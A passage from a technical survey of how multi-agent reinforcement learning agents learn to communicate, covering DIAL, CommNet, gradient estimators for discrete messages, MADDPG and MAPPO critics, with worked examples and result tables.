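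In the multi-step game, each agent sent one bit per step for five steps and had to guess the other's digit at the end. The last bit arrived too late to help, so each agent had four useful bits to convey one of ten possible digits. The reward came only at the end, 0.5 for each correct guess.

DIAL did much better than RIAL on both games, and parameter sharing was crucial to reaching the best protocol. RIAL moved between poor solutions in the colour-digit game and failed to learn the multi-step game, where the DIAL agents learned a binary code for the digits. The early bits in the multi-step game bring no reward for several steps, so a sender that learns from reward has to work out much later whether they helped. In DIAL, the gradient of the final error passes back through the chain of messages to each bit.

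These results are ten years old, and the tasks were small. RIAL was also a weak comparison, since it had no critic and no baseline. The experiments show that a gradient through the channel can help a great deal, but they don't compare it with the better score-based methods that followed.

### Noise that forces a message into bits

A real number can carry far more than one bit. If the agents learn to use that extra capacity during training, their protocol breaks when the DRU starts rounding. The noise makes the extra capacity harder to use, because the receiver can only tell two values apart if they differ by much more than the noise, and the logistic function limits how far apart they can be. Foerster and colleagues estimated that once the noise has a standard deviation above 2, the receiver can reliably distinguish only two values, or one bit.

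"Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" found that adding noise to the channel was essential for successful training. In the prisoners' riddle, the sender's outputs clustered around the middle of the range without noise and split into two groups when noise was added.

The amount of noise needed depended on how much the agents could gain by packing extra information into their messages. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in the multi-step digit game, agents that could send only one bit did pack in extra information, so they performed about 30% worse after rounding than in training. Agents with four bits lost nothing, because they could already name the digit and a finer code would not have helped them.

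Channel noise can push a sender toward discrete signals even when no gradient passes back through the channel. *Communications that Emerge through Reinforcement Learning Using a (Recurrent) Neural Network* (2017) describes a 2005 experiment in which a sender learned by reinforcement to emit two continuous signals, which a receiver used to reach a goal in one step. Without noise, the receiver still reached the goal, but the signals varied irregularly with its position. With noise, the signals became almost binary, and the pair had in effect learned a two-bit code.

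### CommNet, the continuous case

Some systems avoid rounding by letting agents exchange real numbers during execution as well as training. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced one called CommNet. Each agent's network has a hidden state, a list of numbers summarising what it has processed so far. In a round of communication, each agent receives the average of the other agents' hidden states and combines it with its own. After a few rounds, each agent picks an action. The team therefore amounts to one large network, and ordinary backpropagation trains the communication. The actions are still sampled, so training them requires a policy gradient.

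One test simulated a road junction with up to ten cars, each able to see only the cells next to it. A run of 40 steps counted as a failure if any two cars collided. The researchers compared CommNet with cars that learned by policy gradient which discrete symbols to send, and with cars that did not communicate. The table gives failure rates for three types of network.

| Communication | Feedforward network | Recurrent network | LSTM (a recurrent network with longer memory) |
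|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 19.5% | 9.4% |
| Discrete symbols, policy gradient | 15.8% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| CommNet | 2.2% | 7.6% | 1.6% |

The comparison does not isolate the value of the gradient, because the CommNet cars also sent much more information, using vectors of 50 real numbers where the others sent single symbols. On an easier junction, the discrete symbols worked nearly as well, with a failure rate of 1.1% against 0.3%. On a harder one with four connected junctions, CommNet failed 22.5% of the time and the discrete agents failed 28.2% of the time, slightly more than the 26.9% for cars that did not communicate.

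### Estimated gradients for discrete symbols

The DRU is one way to train a discrete message with gradients, but the receiver trains on values such as 0.8 that it will never receive after training. Several other methods exist, mostly from research on neural networks with discrete internal variables. Many give a *biased* gradient, meaning that its average over many samples differs from the true gradient.

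The **straight-through estimator** sends an actual 0 or 1 but, in the backward pass, treats the rounding step as if it had returned its input unchanged. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. It describes the estimator as clearly biased, with a gradient estimate that has the right sign for a single layer of units but not necessarily through several.

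The straight-through estimator is biased because it uses the slope of the error at the sampled bit instead of comparing the errors for the two possible bits. Suppose the sender emits a 1 with probability *p*, and the receiver's error is (*m* − 0.4)². The error is 0.16 for *m* = 0 and 0.36 for *m* = 1, so the sender should send 1 less often. The slope is −0.8 at 0 and +1.2 at 1, which gives an average of −0.8 + 2*p*. If *p* = 0.1, the average is −0.6, and the sender wrongly learns to send 1 more often. Even for a single layer, the sign of the estimate is therefore reliable only if the error steadily rises or steadily falls between 0 and 1.

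Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, describe this error as a crude numerical approximation. The true gradient depends on the difference in loss between two symbols, and the straight-through estimator replaces that difference with the slope at one of them. ReinMax, a 2023 method, averages the slopes at both symbols. In the example, this gives (−0.8 + 1.2)/2 = 0.2, which is the correct value.

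ReinMax gives noisier gradients than the straight-through estimator, though. In a network that compressed images into discrete codes, the gradients' standard deviation was 7.4 with ReinMax and 2.7 with the straight-through estimator. Wang and Bui propose two variants that reduce the noise. These trained such networks better than ReinMax did, but Wang and Bui did not test them on communicating agents. Computing the exact gradient would require evaluating the loss once for every possible symbol, or 256 times for a one-byte message.

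**The Gumbel-softmax trick.** A program can draw a symbol by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each symbol's probability and picking the largest total. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replace "pick the largest" with a smooth version:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

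Here π<sub>i</sub> is the probability of symbol *i*, g<sub>i</sub> is its random number, and τ is the temperature. Suppose two symbols have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and random numbers 0.1 and 0.6. The first symbol has the larger total, so ordinary sampling would send (1, 0). With a temperature of 1, the formula gives (0.59, 0.41), a blend of the two symbols. With a temperature of 0.1, it gives (0.97, 0.03), which is nearly a real symbol.

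A low temperature makes the messages more realistic but the gradients noisier. At 0.1, the output hardly responds to the sender's parameters unless the two totals are almost tied, when it responds very strongly. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

*The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which introduced the same method independently, explains the bias. The gradients are correct on average for the blended messages, but not for the discrete ones that the agents will eventually send. A straight-through version sends the discrete symbol and uses the blend only to calculate the gradient. Lowe and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax trick in MADDPG so that a critic's gradient could reach a discrete message.

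A biased gradient can be more useful than an unbiased one, because noise can do more harm than bias. Jang and colleagues showed this on a task without agents, training a network with discrete internal variables to predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. The unbiased score-based estimator reached a loss of 73.1. The biased estimators did better, with losses of 61.8 for straight-through, 59.7 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 59.0 for ordinary Gumbel-softmax.

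### Removing the bias with shared randomness

*Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise* (Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues, 2020) introduced the shared-noise rounding that Kapoor and colleagues later built on. This rounding method sends discrete messages and still gives an unbiased gradient.

Suppose the sender wants to send 0.30 and the channel divides the number line into steps of width 0.25. With ordinary rounding, the receiver gets the centre of the step, 0.375. The receiver would get the same value for 0.31, so the derivative is zero. In the randomised version, both agents draw the same random number between −0.125 and +0.125, for example 0.06. The sender adds it and gets 0.36, which falls in the same step, so the receiver subtracts 0.06 from 0.375 and gets 0.315. If they had drawn −0.10 instead, the sender would have got 0.20, which falls in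 the step below. The receiver would then have added 0.10 to that step's centre, 0.125, and got 0.225.

Over all possible draws, the receiver gets 0.30 plus an error spread evenly between −0.125 and +0.125. The error has the same distribution whatever number the sender starts with, so a small change in that number shifts everything the receiver might get by the same amount, and the derivative is 1. The same rounding takes place in training and in use, so the receiver does not face a new kind of message after training, but the error remains.

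**Channels with unknown noise.** If the channel corrupts some symbols differently from others, the error depends on the message. Freed and colleagues solve this by having both agents shuffle the list of symbols in the same random way before each message. After unshuffling, a corrupted symbol becomes a random one, whichever symbol the sender chose. They also place the signal on a circle so that it has no ends.

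The method was tested with two agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Each agent saw the other's goal but not its own, and could send 40 bits per step.

- Without channel noise, the agents learned almost as fast as agents that exchanged real numbers, and much faster than agents that learned their bits by reinforcement.
- When the channel flipped 10% of the zeros and 5% of the ones, the method still worked but learned more slowly and ended with worse results. Reinforcement failed completely.
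- Naming one of 100 cells takes at least 6.64 bits. Agents with only 5 bits did slightly worse than those with plenty, and agents with 2 bits did far worse.

The results were weaker on a second task, in which agents searched for goals they could see only from close by. Without noise, agents trained with the new method beat agents that did not communicate, but got stuck at a solution that agents with real-valued messages escaped. With noise, both the new method and reinforcement were unstable.

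The original method works for numbers between 0 and 1. Kapoor and colleagues extended it to any real number and added a penalty for long messages. Sending a number *z* takes at most about log<sub>2</sub>(2|*z*|/δ + 1) bits, where δ is the width of a step. This bound has a derivative, so the sender can learn to use fewer bits when it has less information to send.

In one test, a sender told a receiver which of six places on a grid was the goal. The most common goal came up 51.5% of the time and the rarest 0.3%. The agents always succeeded, and the sender used an average of 0.25 bits for the most common goal and 15.98 for the rarest. An efficient code also uses shorter messages for more common goals, but this one averaged 4.75 bits per message, while the theoretical minimum was 1.81. Kapoor and colleagues compare it with a fixed-length code of 6 bits, enough for all 64 cells of the grid, but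 a fixed-length code for the six goals that occurred needs only 3 bits.

Kapoor and colleagues also added their method to four existing systems and to a general-purpose model of their own, and tested all five on road junctions, a pursuit game and simulated football. The agents sent roughly 10 to 180,000 times fewer bits than the versions using 32-bit numbers. The effect on success was mostly unclear, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate included zero in 26 of the 30 comparisons. Of the other four, two showed a gain and two a loss. The largest reported gain, 467%, lies outside its own interval of 12% to 428%, so it deserves little weight. The results support the claim that agents can save a lot of bandwidth, but not that they perform better.

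The method often beat plain straight-through rounding, but not always. In the hardest pursuit game, one system's success rate was 110% to 156% higher with the method than with straight-through rounding to 4, 8 or 16 bits. On the harder road junction, another system did 7% worse with it than with 4-bit rounding.

### Five ways to make bits, compared

Researchers had tried most of these methods in different systems and on different tasks, so it was hard to say which was best. *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) compared five of them in DIAL on the same tasks. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to more tasks. Neither comparison included shared randomness.

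The fifth method, the ST-DRU, was new and combines the straight-through estimator with the DRU. It adds noise and rounds to a real bit, then uses the DRU's smooth function to calculate the gradient. The receiver therefore gets real bits from the start.

In the first three tasks in the table, each agent gets a number, broadcasts one message, and then says whether all the agents have the same number. The team earns one point for each correct answer, so guessing earns half the maximum. In the third task, there is a 50% chance that the channel flips one bit of a message. The last two rows show the speaker-listener task, where scores closer to zero are better. In the final row, a centralised critic trains the actions, while the receiver's gradient still trains the messages. Each figure is an average over five runs.

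| Task | DRU | Straight-through | Gumbel-softmax | ST-DRU | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 4 numbers (maximum 3) | 2.92 | 3.00 | 2.69 | 2.94 | 2.91 |
| 5 agents, 256 numbers (maximum 5) | 4.60 | 4.97 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| 10 agents, 2 numbers, bit errors (maximum 10) | 9.90 | 5.14 | 9.89 | 9.91 | 9.84 |
| Speaker-listener, DIAL | −22.3 | −32.2 | −21.5 | −30.0 | −24.2 |
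| Speaker-listener, DIAL with a critic | −13.1 | −23.5 | −14.1 | −13.3 | −15.2 |

The straight-through estimator was the best method on the first two tasks and the worst on the rest. With 256 numbers, it came close to the maximum after 5,000 training iterations, while the other methods only began to improve after 15,000. The other methods add noise, which hides the message until the sender learns to produce large outputs. But noise also makes the sender try different messages. The researchers think this is why the other methods learned to cope with bit errors, which requires a three-bit code, while the straight-through agents, which sent the same message for both numbers, did little better than guessing.

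The first comparison recommends the DRU, the ST-DRU or the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, because their results were the most consistent. The second recommends the ST-DRU, because it was the only method that did not fail on any task. The recommendations differ because of a version of the speaker-listener task with several receivers. On that task, the ST-DRU and the Gumbel-softmax scored about −19.5, while the rest scored between −27 and −29, close to the −30 that agents can get without communicating.

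On the ordinary speaker-listener task with DIAL, the ST-DRU scored −30.0, much closer to the worst method than to the best, so the claim that it never fails is overstated. Results on that task varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 4.5 to 9.4. The safest conclusion is that noise during training helps on difficult tasks, and that no method is best on all of them.

### What the route requires

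Computing the receiver's derivatives requires backpropagating through its network, which normally means having its weights. Freed and colleagues assume a central server that collects every agent's observations and the sender's original signals. They suggest that a receiver could instead send its gradient back over the same channel, rounded in the same randomised way, but they had not tried this.

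Training needs a differentiable stand-in for any part of the channel that has no usable derivative, such as the DRU for a one-bit link. If the stand-in is inaccurate, the sender learns a code suited to the stand-in rather than the real channel. Randomised encoding avoids the need to model a digital link, but Kapoor and colleagues leave open what happens if the random-number generators at the two ends lose synchronisation.

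The gradient usually gives the sender a goal it shares with the receiver. CommNet assumes that all agents receive the same reward. In DIAL, the gradient trains the sender to make the receiver's predictions more accurate. This helps both agents if they share a reward, but a sender with different interests could learn to reveal information that the receiver will use against it. Such a sender would need the derivative of its own return, which the receiver's error does not provide.

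Where these conditions hold, agents can learn to communicate without a reward. Freed and colleagues point out that the receiver's error can come from any objective, including imitation of an expert. If an expert can demonstrate good actions, the agents can learn from the gradient what to tell each other, even though the expert never sends a message.

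## How does a centralised critic teach an agent what to say?

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), introduced by Lowe and colleagues in 2017, trains a sender with the gradient of a critic, a network that predicts the return, so it needs no derivative from the receiver. Each agent has its own centralised critic, which is discarded after training. The idea of planning together for a team whose members will act separately is much older. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces it to work on team decisions from 1955.

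### One critic for each agent

In a system of *N* agents, agent *i* observes o<sub>i</sub>, and its policy μ<sub>i</sub>, a network with parameters θ<sub>i</sub>, outputs an action a<sub>i</sub>. The policy is deterministic, meaning it outputs the action itself instead of a probability for each action. A sender's message is all or part of its action. **x** denotes all the agents' observations together, plus anything else the trainer knows about the state.

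Agent *i*'s critic, Q<sub>i</sub>(**x**, a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>N</sub>), predicts agent *i*'s own return. The trainer stores every step of play in a replay buffer and fits the critic to random samples from it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_i(\mathbf{x},a_1,\dots,a_N)-y\big)^2\Big],\qquad y = r_i+\gamma\,Q_i'(\mathbf{x}',a_1',\dots,a_N').$$

The target *y* is the current reward plus the discounted prediction for the next step, where γ is the discount and **x**′ is the next set of observations. Q<sub>i</sub>′ is a slow copy of the critic that moves 1% of the way towards the current critic at each update, which keeps the target steady. The next actions a′<sub>k</sub> come from similar slow copies of the agents' policies. Lowe and colleagues' printed formula gives these policy copies the old observations, which appears to be a mistake. The code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement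 Learning* (2026) gives them the next observations. The difference matters for communication because a receiver gets the message in its next observation.

The policy then follows the critic's slope:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(\mathbf{x},a_1,\dots,a_N)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\Big].$$

The agent again learns through the chain rule, with the critic's predicted return in place of the receiver's error. The other agents' actions come from the stored record.

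### Why the critic takes in everyone's actions

If a critic takes in only one agent's action, the same action in the same situation leads to different results as the other agents learn. Once the critic has all the actions, the other agents' policies make no further difference to what happens next:

$$P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)=P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N).$$

Old records therefore remain accurate, and MADDPG can use the replay buffer that Foerster and colleagues had to switch off for RIAL. In the parity game, "*s*<sub>1</sub> = 1, *s*<sub>2</sub> = 0 and *a* = 1 wins" is always true, but how often "*s*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *m* = 1 wins" is true depends on the receiver's policy at the time.

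This argument covers only the transition from one step to the next. The return also depends on the agents' later actions, which change as they learn, so the critic's target is still non-stationary. For a sender, this remaining non-stationarity is the important part.

### One update for a sender

Take a sender that can emit three symbols and a receiver that acts on them. One round of training goes as follows.

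1. The trainer draws a batch of stored steps.
2. For each one, the slow copies of the policies choose next actions from the next observations, and the slow copy of the sender's critic values the result. This gives *y*.
3. The sender's critic moves its prediction towards *y*.
4. The sender's network produces a new message from the stored observation. Because a symbol has no slope, the Gumbel-softmax relaxation turns it into a blend, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).
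5. The blend goes into the critic's message input, with the stored observations and the other agents' stored actions in the remaining inputs. Backpropagation from the predicted return to the message input gives one number for each symbol, for example (+0.3, −0.1, −0.2).
6. Backpropagation continues through the relaxation into the sender's parameters, which here makes the first symbol more likely.
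7. The slow copies move 1% closer to the current networks.

The derivative passes through the critic and the relaxed message but not through the receiver. The trainer uses the receiver's policy only in step 2, and just for its output.

### The parity game, answered at once

Suppose the receiver in the parity game reads *m* and picks *a* within the same time step, and the sender's critic takes in both private bits, the message and the receiver's action. The game ends there, so the return is the reward:

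$$Q(s_1,s_2,m,a)=(-1)^{s_1+s_2+a}.$$

The message does not appear in this formula, so the derivative with respect to it is zero. A message affects the reward only by changing the receiver's action, and the derivative holds that action fixed. Training the critic better makes the problem worse, because a perfect critic gives the sender no gradient.

An imperfect critic may still have some slope. If the receiver follows the rule *a* = *s*<sub>2</sub> XOR *m* in every record, then (−1)<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub>+*m*</sup> fits the data as well as the correct formula, and the network could learn either. Once the receiver sometimes departs from the rule, only the correct formula fits.

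Leaving *a* out of the critic's inputs restores the message's slope. The critic then averages over the receiver's behaviour, so its value is (2*p* − 1)(−1)<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub>+*m*</sup>, where *p* is the probability that the receiver follows the rule. With the relaxed message *z* from the DIAL example, the slope has size 0.2 at *p* = 0.6 and the correct sign. But the critic's value now depends on *p*, so training on records from an earlier receiver biases its estimates. In a game where the receiver answers at once, including *a* makes the critic's problem stationary but also removes the message's slope.

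Lowe and colleagues also give a score-based version, in which the critic's value multiplies the gradient of the message's log-probability. This version does work when the receiver answers at once, provided the records are fresh, because the receiver's action varies with the message from one play to the next. But the critic adds nothing, because its value equals the reward of +1 or −1. The sender is therefore learning by REINFORCE again, and 40% of its steps go in the wrong direction at *p* = 0.6.

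### The parity game, answered one step later

MADDPG as published avoids the zero slope because all the agents choose their actions at the same time, from what they have already observed. A message can therefore reach the receiver only with the next observation.

Let the sender emit *m* at step 1 and the receiver answer at step 2. There is no reward at step 1, so the critic's target there is γQ′(**x**′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the answer that the slow copy of the receiver's policy gives to *s*<sub>2</sub> and *m*. If that copy follows the rule with probability *p*′, the critic learns

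$$Q(s_1,m)=\gamma\,(2p'-1)\,(-1)^{s_1+m}.$$

The slope with respect to *z* now has magnitude γ(2*p*′ − 1), which is 0.19 for *p*′ = 0.6 and Lowe and colleagues' discount of 0.95. The message's value comes entirely through *a*′. Old records do no harm here because the trainer recomputes the receiver's answer each time instead of using the recorded one.

The copy lags behind the receiver, though. Moving 1% of the way per update, it closes half of any gap in about 69 updates. If the receiver switches quickly from *p* = 0.4 to *p* = 0.6, the critic keeps steering the sender towards the wrong message until the copy has passed one half and the critic has then fitted the new target. Updating the copy faster would shorten the delay but make the target less steady, which the copy is meant to prevent.

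If the receiver ignores the message, *p*′ is one half on average and the slope is zero, as it was for DIAL. The sender therefore learns nothing from the critic about what to say.

The receiver also benefits from its own critic, because that critic takes in *s*<sub>1</sub>, which the receiver never observes. The critic's slope points to the winning action on every play, whether or not the receiver chose it. This removes the noise from the receiver's own choices but not from the sender's. If the sender's bit is truthful 60% of the time, the winning action matches the rule only 60% of the time.

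### The 2017 results

In the speaker-listener task, where independent learners had mostly sent the receiver to the middle of the landmarks, receivers trained with MADDPG reached the target in 84.0% of episodes after 25,000 episodes of training. Their average distance from the target was 0.133, against 0.456 for DDPG, the best of the independent methods. Even pairs that had learned the task sometimes hovered just outside the target, so 84.0% is not the share of training runs that succeeded. DDPG is MADDPG without the other agents' observations and actions in the critic, so the comparison is a fairly clean test of the centralised critic. Later results from Papoudakis and colleagues showed that the margin depends partly on the settings.

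Step 2 of the update assumes that the trainer has every agent's policy. Lowe and colleagues also tried a version in which each agent learns a model of the others by making their observed actions as probable as possible, with a small bonus for keeping the model's predictions spread out. On the speaker-listener task, the agents did as well with these models as with the true policies and took about as long to learn, even though the sender's model of the receiver was fairly inaccurate. The parity game suggests why this need not matter. A model that estimates *p*′ as 0.9 when it is really 0.6 still gives the right sign, but an estimate on the wrong side of one half would reverse the sign and harm learning.

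Unlike DIAL, MADDPG can train agents with opposed rewards, because each agent has a critic for its own return. Lowe and colleagues tested this on a task in which Alice must send Bob one of two possible messages while Eve listens in. Alice and Bob share a random key that Eve does not have, and they lose reward when Eve reconstructs the message.

| Eve trained with | Alice and Bob trained with | Gap (percentage points) | Bob correct | Eve correct |
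|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG (stronger Eve) | MADDPG | 44.4 | 96.5% | 52.1% |
| MADDPG (stronger Eve) | DDPG | 1.0 | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| DDPG (weaker Eve) | MADDPG | 52.4 | 96.8% | 44.4% |
| DDPG (weaker Eve) | DDPG | 25.1 | 92.7% | 67.6% |

Lowe and colleagues highlight the gaps of 52.4 and 25.1, both against the weaker Eve, but the comparison against the stronger Eve is more informative. Against her, the MADDPG pair kept its secret, as Eve did about as well as the 50% she would get by guessing, while the DDPG pair had almost no advantage over her. Rewards in this game can swing widely during training because each side keeps adapting to the other.

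The authors name one drawback of their method, which is that the critic's input grows with the number of agents.

### A shared memory as the channel

In MADDPG the agents have a channel only if the task includes one. Pesce and Montana (2019), in *Improving Coordination in Small-Scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning through Memory-Driven Communication*, added one in the form of a shared memory of 200 real numbers, which the agents keep after training. Within each time step the agents take turns. An agent first reads the memory **m**, multiplying each entry by a learned weight between 0 and 1. It then writes

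$$\mathbf{m}'=\mathbf{g}\odot\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{f}\odot\mathbf{m},$$

where **c** is the new content, **g** and **f** are learned weights that set how much new content to add and how much of the old to keep, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The agent picks its action from its observation, what it read and what it has just written. The next agent then finds the updated memory.

Pesce and Montana train this with MADDPG's critics, which take in all the observations and actions but not the memory. The critic's gradient therefore reaches the writing weights only through the writer's own action, and the update doesn't measure what the next agent did with the memory. Adding the memory to the critic's inputs would not capture that agent's immediate response either, because the agent responds within the same step and its action is already an input.

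The agents still benefited, at least on one task. The table shows average reward over 1,000 test episodes with two agents, on the four tasks that required the most coordination. "Shared observations" is MADDPG with every policy receiving every agent's observations, during and after training.

| Task | MADDPG | Shared observations | CommNet | Memory-driven MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two landmarks at the same time | 75.8 | 192.9 | 188.0 | 92.9 |
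| Reach them one after the other | 126.0 | 117.5 | 131.7 | 130.2 |
| Reach them together, then swap | 125.6 | 87.0 | 109.6 | 129.6 |
| Catch food together, avoid poison | 262.3 | 99.3 | 139.3 | 504.0 |

The memory nearly doubled the reward on the food task. On the two middle tasks, its lead over plain MADDPG was small compared with the standard deviation across episodes, which was 33 to 50. On the first task, simply sharing observations did twice as well as the memory. Perhaps an agent writes to the memory what helps it choose its own action, and its partner learns to use that.

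### Does the extra information improve the gradient?

Many later papers credited centralised critics with better cooperation, faster training or lower variance. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) pointed out that nobody had proved or tested these claims. They compared agents with private critics to agents that share a centralised one, using the score-based gradient and assuming exact critics.

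Let *h*<sub>i</sub> be everything that agent *i* has observed and done so far, and **h** the same for the whole team. An exact private critic is the average of the centralised one over what agent *i* cannot see:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\mid h_i,a_i\big].$$

The update multiplies the critic's value by the gradient of log π<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>|h<sub>i</sub>), which depends only on *h*<sub>i</sub> and *a*<sub>i</sub>. Averaging over the other agents therefore gives the same expected update with either critic.

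A centralised critic therefore cannot lead agents out of a coordination trap. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each pick one of three actions.

| | Agent 1 picks A | Agent 1 picks B | Agent 1 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 picks A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 picks B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2 picks C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If agent 2 picks at random, agent 1 gets an average reward of −6.3 for A and 3.7 for C. A centralised critic learns that the reward is 11 when both agents pick A, but agent 1's update for A still averages over 11, −30 and 0. In 50 runs of each method, the agents settled on C with both kinds of critic, while a single controller choosing for both agents found the reward of 11. The parity game has the same problem when sender and receiver both start at even odds, because the expected update there is zero with either critic.

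**Variance.** Lyu and colleagues also prove that the centralised critic's update is at least as noisy as the private critic's, because its value varies with things that agent *i* does not control. The difference can be large. In the parity game with *s*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *p* = 0.6, suppose the receiver answers at once and the sender starts out equally likely to send either bit. An exact private critic values the two messages at +0.2 and −0.2, so every update to the sender's parameter is +0.1, in the right direction and with no noise. An exact centralised critic returns the reward itself, so the sender takes the same noisy steps as with REINFORCE.

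Lyu and colleagues give the main reply themselves: exact critics are unrealistic. The private critic must learn the value 0.2 from rewards of +1 and −1 while the receiver keeps changing, whereas the centralised critic only needs to see each combination of bits once. Centralising the critic makes the critic easier to train but the policy harder to train, and which effect is larger depends on the task.

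Their proofs also do not cover MADDPG's gradient, which uses the critic's slope instead of its value. The same averaging argument applies when all the agents act at once, because the others' actions do not depend on agent *i*'s, but it fails when the receiver responds within the same step. In the parity game, the private critic's slope is 0.2 at *p* = 0.6, while the centralised critic's slope is zero on every play. Centralising the critic therefore changes the expected gradient for the worse in this game.

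In the 2021 experiments, the two kinds of critic performed about the same on most tasks, and the private one was more reliable on several. One of these was Dec-Tiger, where two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Listening gives the team a reward of −2 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door together gives 20, and opening different doors gives −100. Agents trained with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened a door chosen in advance. On a task in which two agents had to catch a moving target together, the centralised critic fell behind as the grid grew from 4×4 to 12×12. None of these tasks has a message channel, so they provide little evidence about how a critic trains a sender.

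### Critics that see only the state

In a simulator, the critic can use the true state of the world, which is shorter and more accurate than the agents' histories. However, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that replacing the histories with the state can bias the gradient, because the state does not record what the agents have observed.

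Suppose the agents in Dec-Tiger always listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. A critic given only the tiger's position values listening at −18.175, wherever the tiger is. But if both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, listening once more and then opening the right-hand door is worth about +18. (The paper gives 19.93, which leaves out the penalty for listening.) The critic gives listening the same value whether or not the agents know where the tiger is.

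A centralised critic can also make a message look worthless. In the two-step parity game, a critic that estimates value from *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> alone predicts the same return after step 1 whichever message the sender chose, because the message is not part of its input. A sender that learns from the critic's next-step prediction then has no reason to prefer either message.

Lyu and colleagues recommend a critic that takes in both the state and the histories. They prove that it is unbiased but that, with exact critics, it has the noisiest gradient of the critics they compare. It still often did best in their experiments, which they attribute to its being easier to fit. They found no significant differences in performance between critics on most tasks, and suggest that popular benchmarks hide the bias in some critics because the agents can already see nearly everything they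 need.

### MAPPO and the critic as a baseline

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) describes MAPPO, which trains each policy with PPO and gives the centralised critic a smaller role. The critic, V, estimates the value of a situation without taking actions as input, and serves to reduce variance. When the critic has only local inputs, the method is called IPPO, one of the independent learners that did fairly well on the speaker-listener task.

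MAPPO's critic takes in no actions, and therefore no messages, so it cannot give the sender a slope. The sender learns from a score instead, so the zero derivative does not affect it. MAPPO also avoids part of the criticism of centralised critics, because subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged even if the baseline depends on information the agent lacks, as long as it does not depend on the agent's action. Bias can still enter when the critic's prediction for the next step replaces later rewards, as in the example above. According to Lyu and colleagues' 2024 paper, MAPPO's critic takes in both histories and state, which deals with that problem. MAPPO does not solve the problem in the Climb Game, because a baseline cannot change the direction of the average update.

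A better-informed baseline can reduce or increase noise, depending on the policy. In *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) study teams that include strangers the trainer does not control, and ask whether the critic should receive the strangers' histories. In their example, two trained agents and four strangers earn 1 if all six choose the same bit. The strangers are a group that mostly plays either 0 or 1. When the trained agents both play 0 four times out of five, adding the strangers' histories cuts the variance of the estimated advantage of playing 0 from 0.221 to 0.124. When they play 0 only one time in five, the same calculation gives an increase to about 0.265.

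Let *Q* be the value of the agents' chosen action and *V* the baseline, both of which vary with the strangers' histories. The extra information helps if

$$\rho>\frac{\sigma_V}{2\,\sigma_Q},$$

where ρ is the correlation between *Q* and *V* across those histories and the σs are their standard deviations. A baseline removes noise when it rises and falls with the value of the chosen action, and it adds noise when it varies for unrelated reasons. McAlinden and colleagues expect the condition to hold for the actions a policy takes most often, though they have not proved it.

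In the experiments, critics with the extra information did as well or better on every task. For one of the two algorithms tested, the gain was statistically significant with three of four kinds of stranger in a hunting game that needs two agents to catch a stag. These results are consistent with the 2021 theorem, which compares critics whose values serve directly as the score. Here both methods learn from sampled returns, which already contain the other agents' noise, and the baseline can cancel some of that noise.

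### Averaging over the receiver's answer

A baseline computed before the message cannot remove the noise from the receiver's answer, because the receiver has not yet chosen. In the two-step parity game, a critic that takes the two bits and the message as input can value the situation after the message but before the answer. At *p* = 0.6, ignoring the discount, that value is +0.2 or −0.2, which is the score the sender needs. PPO usually uses generalised advantage estimation, which mixes the critic's prediction with the rewards that follow to protect against errors in the critic. This mixing brings back the +1 or −1 from the receiver's random choice.

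*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) identifies this noise in competitive card games, where good players must keep choosing partly at random, so the noise does not fade with training. The paper shows that the noise persists even with a perfect critic for situations. It proposes a centralised critic that also takes in the action of whichever player is moving. At each later step, the method averages over all the actions the player might have chosen, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the one it chose. If the critic is exact, the sampled choices add no noise, and in the parity game the sender's score is +0.2 or −0.2 on every play.

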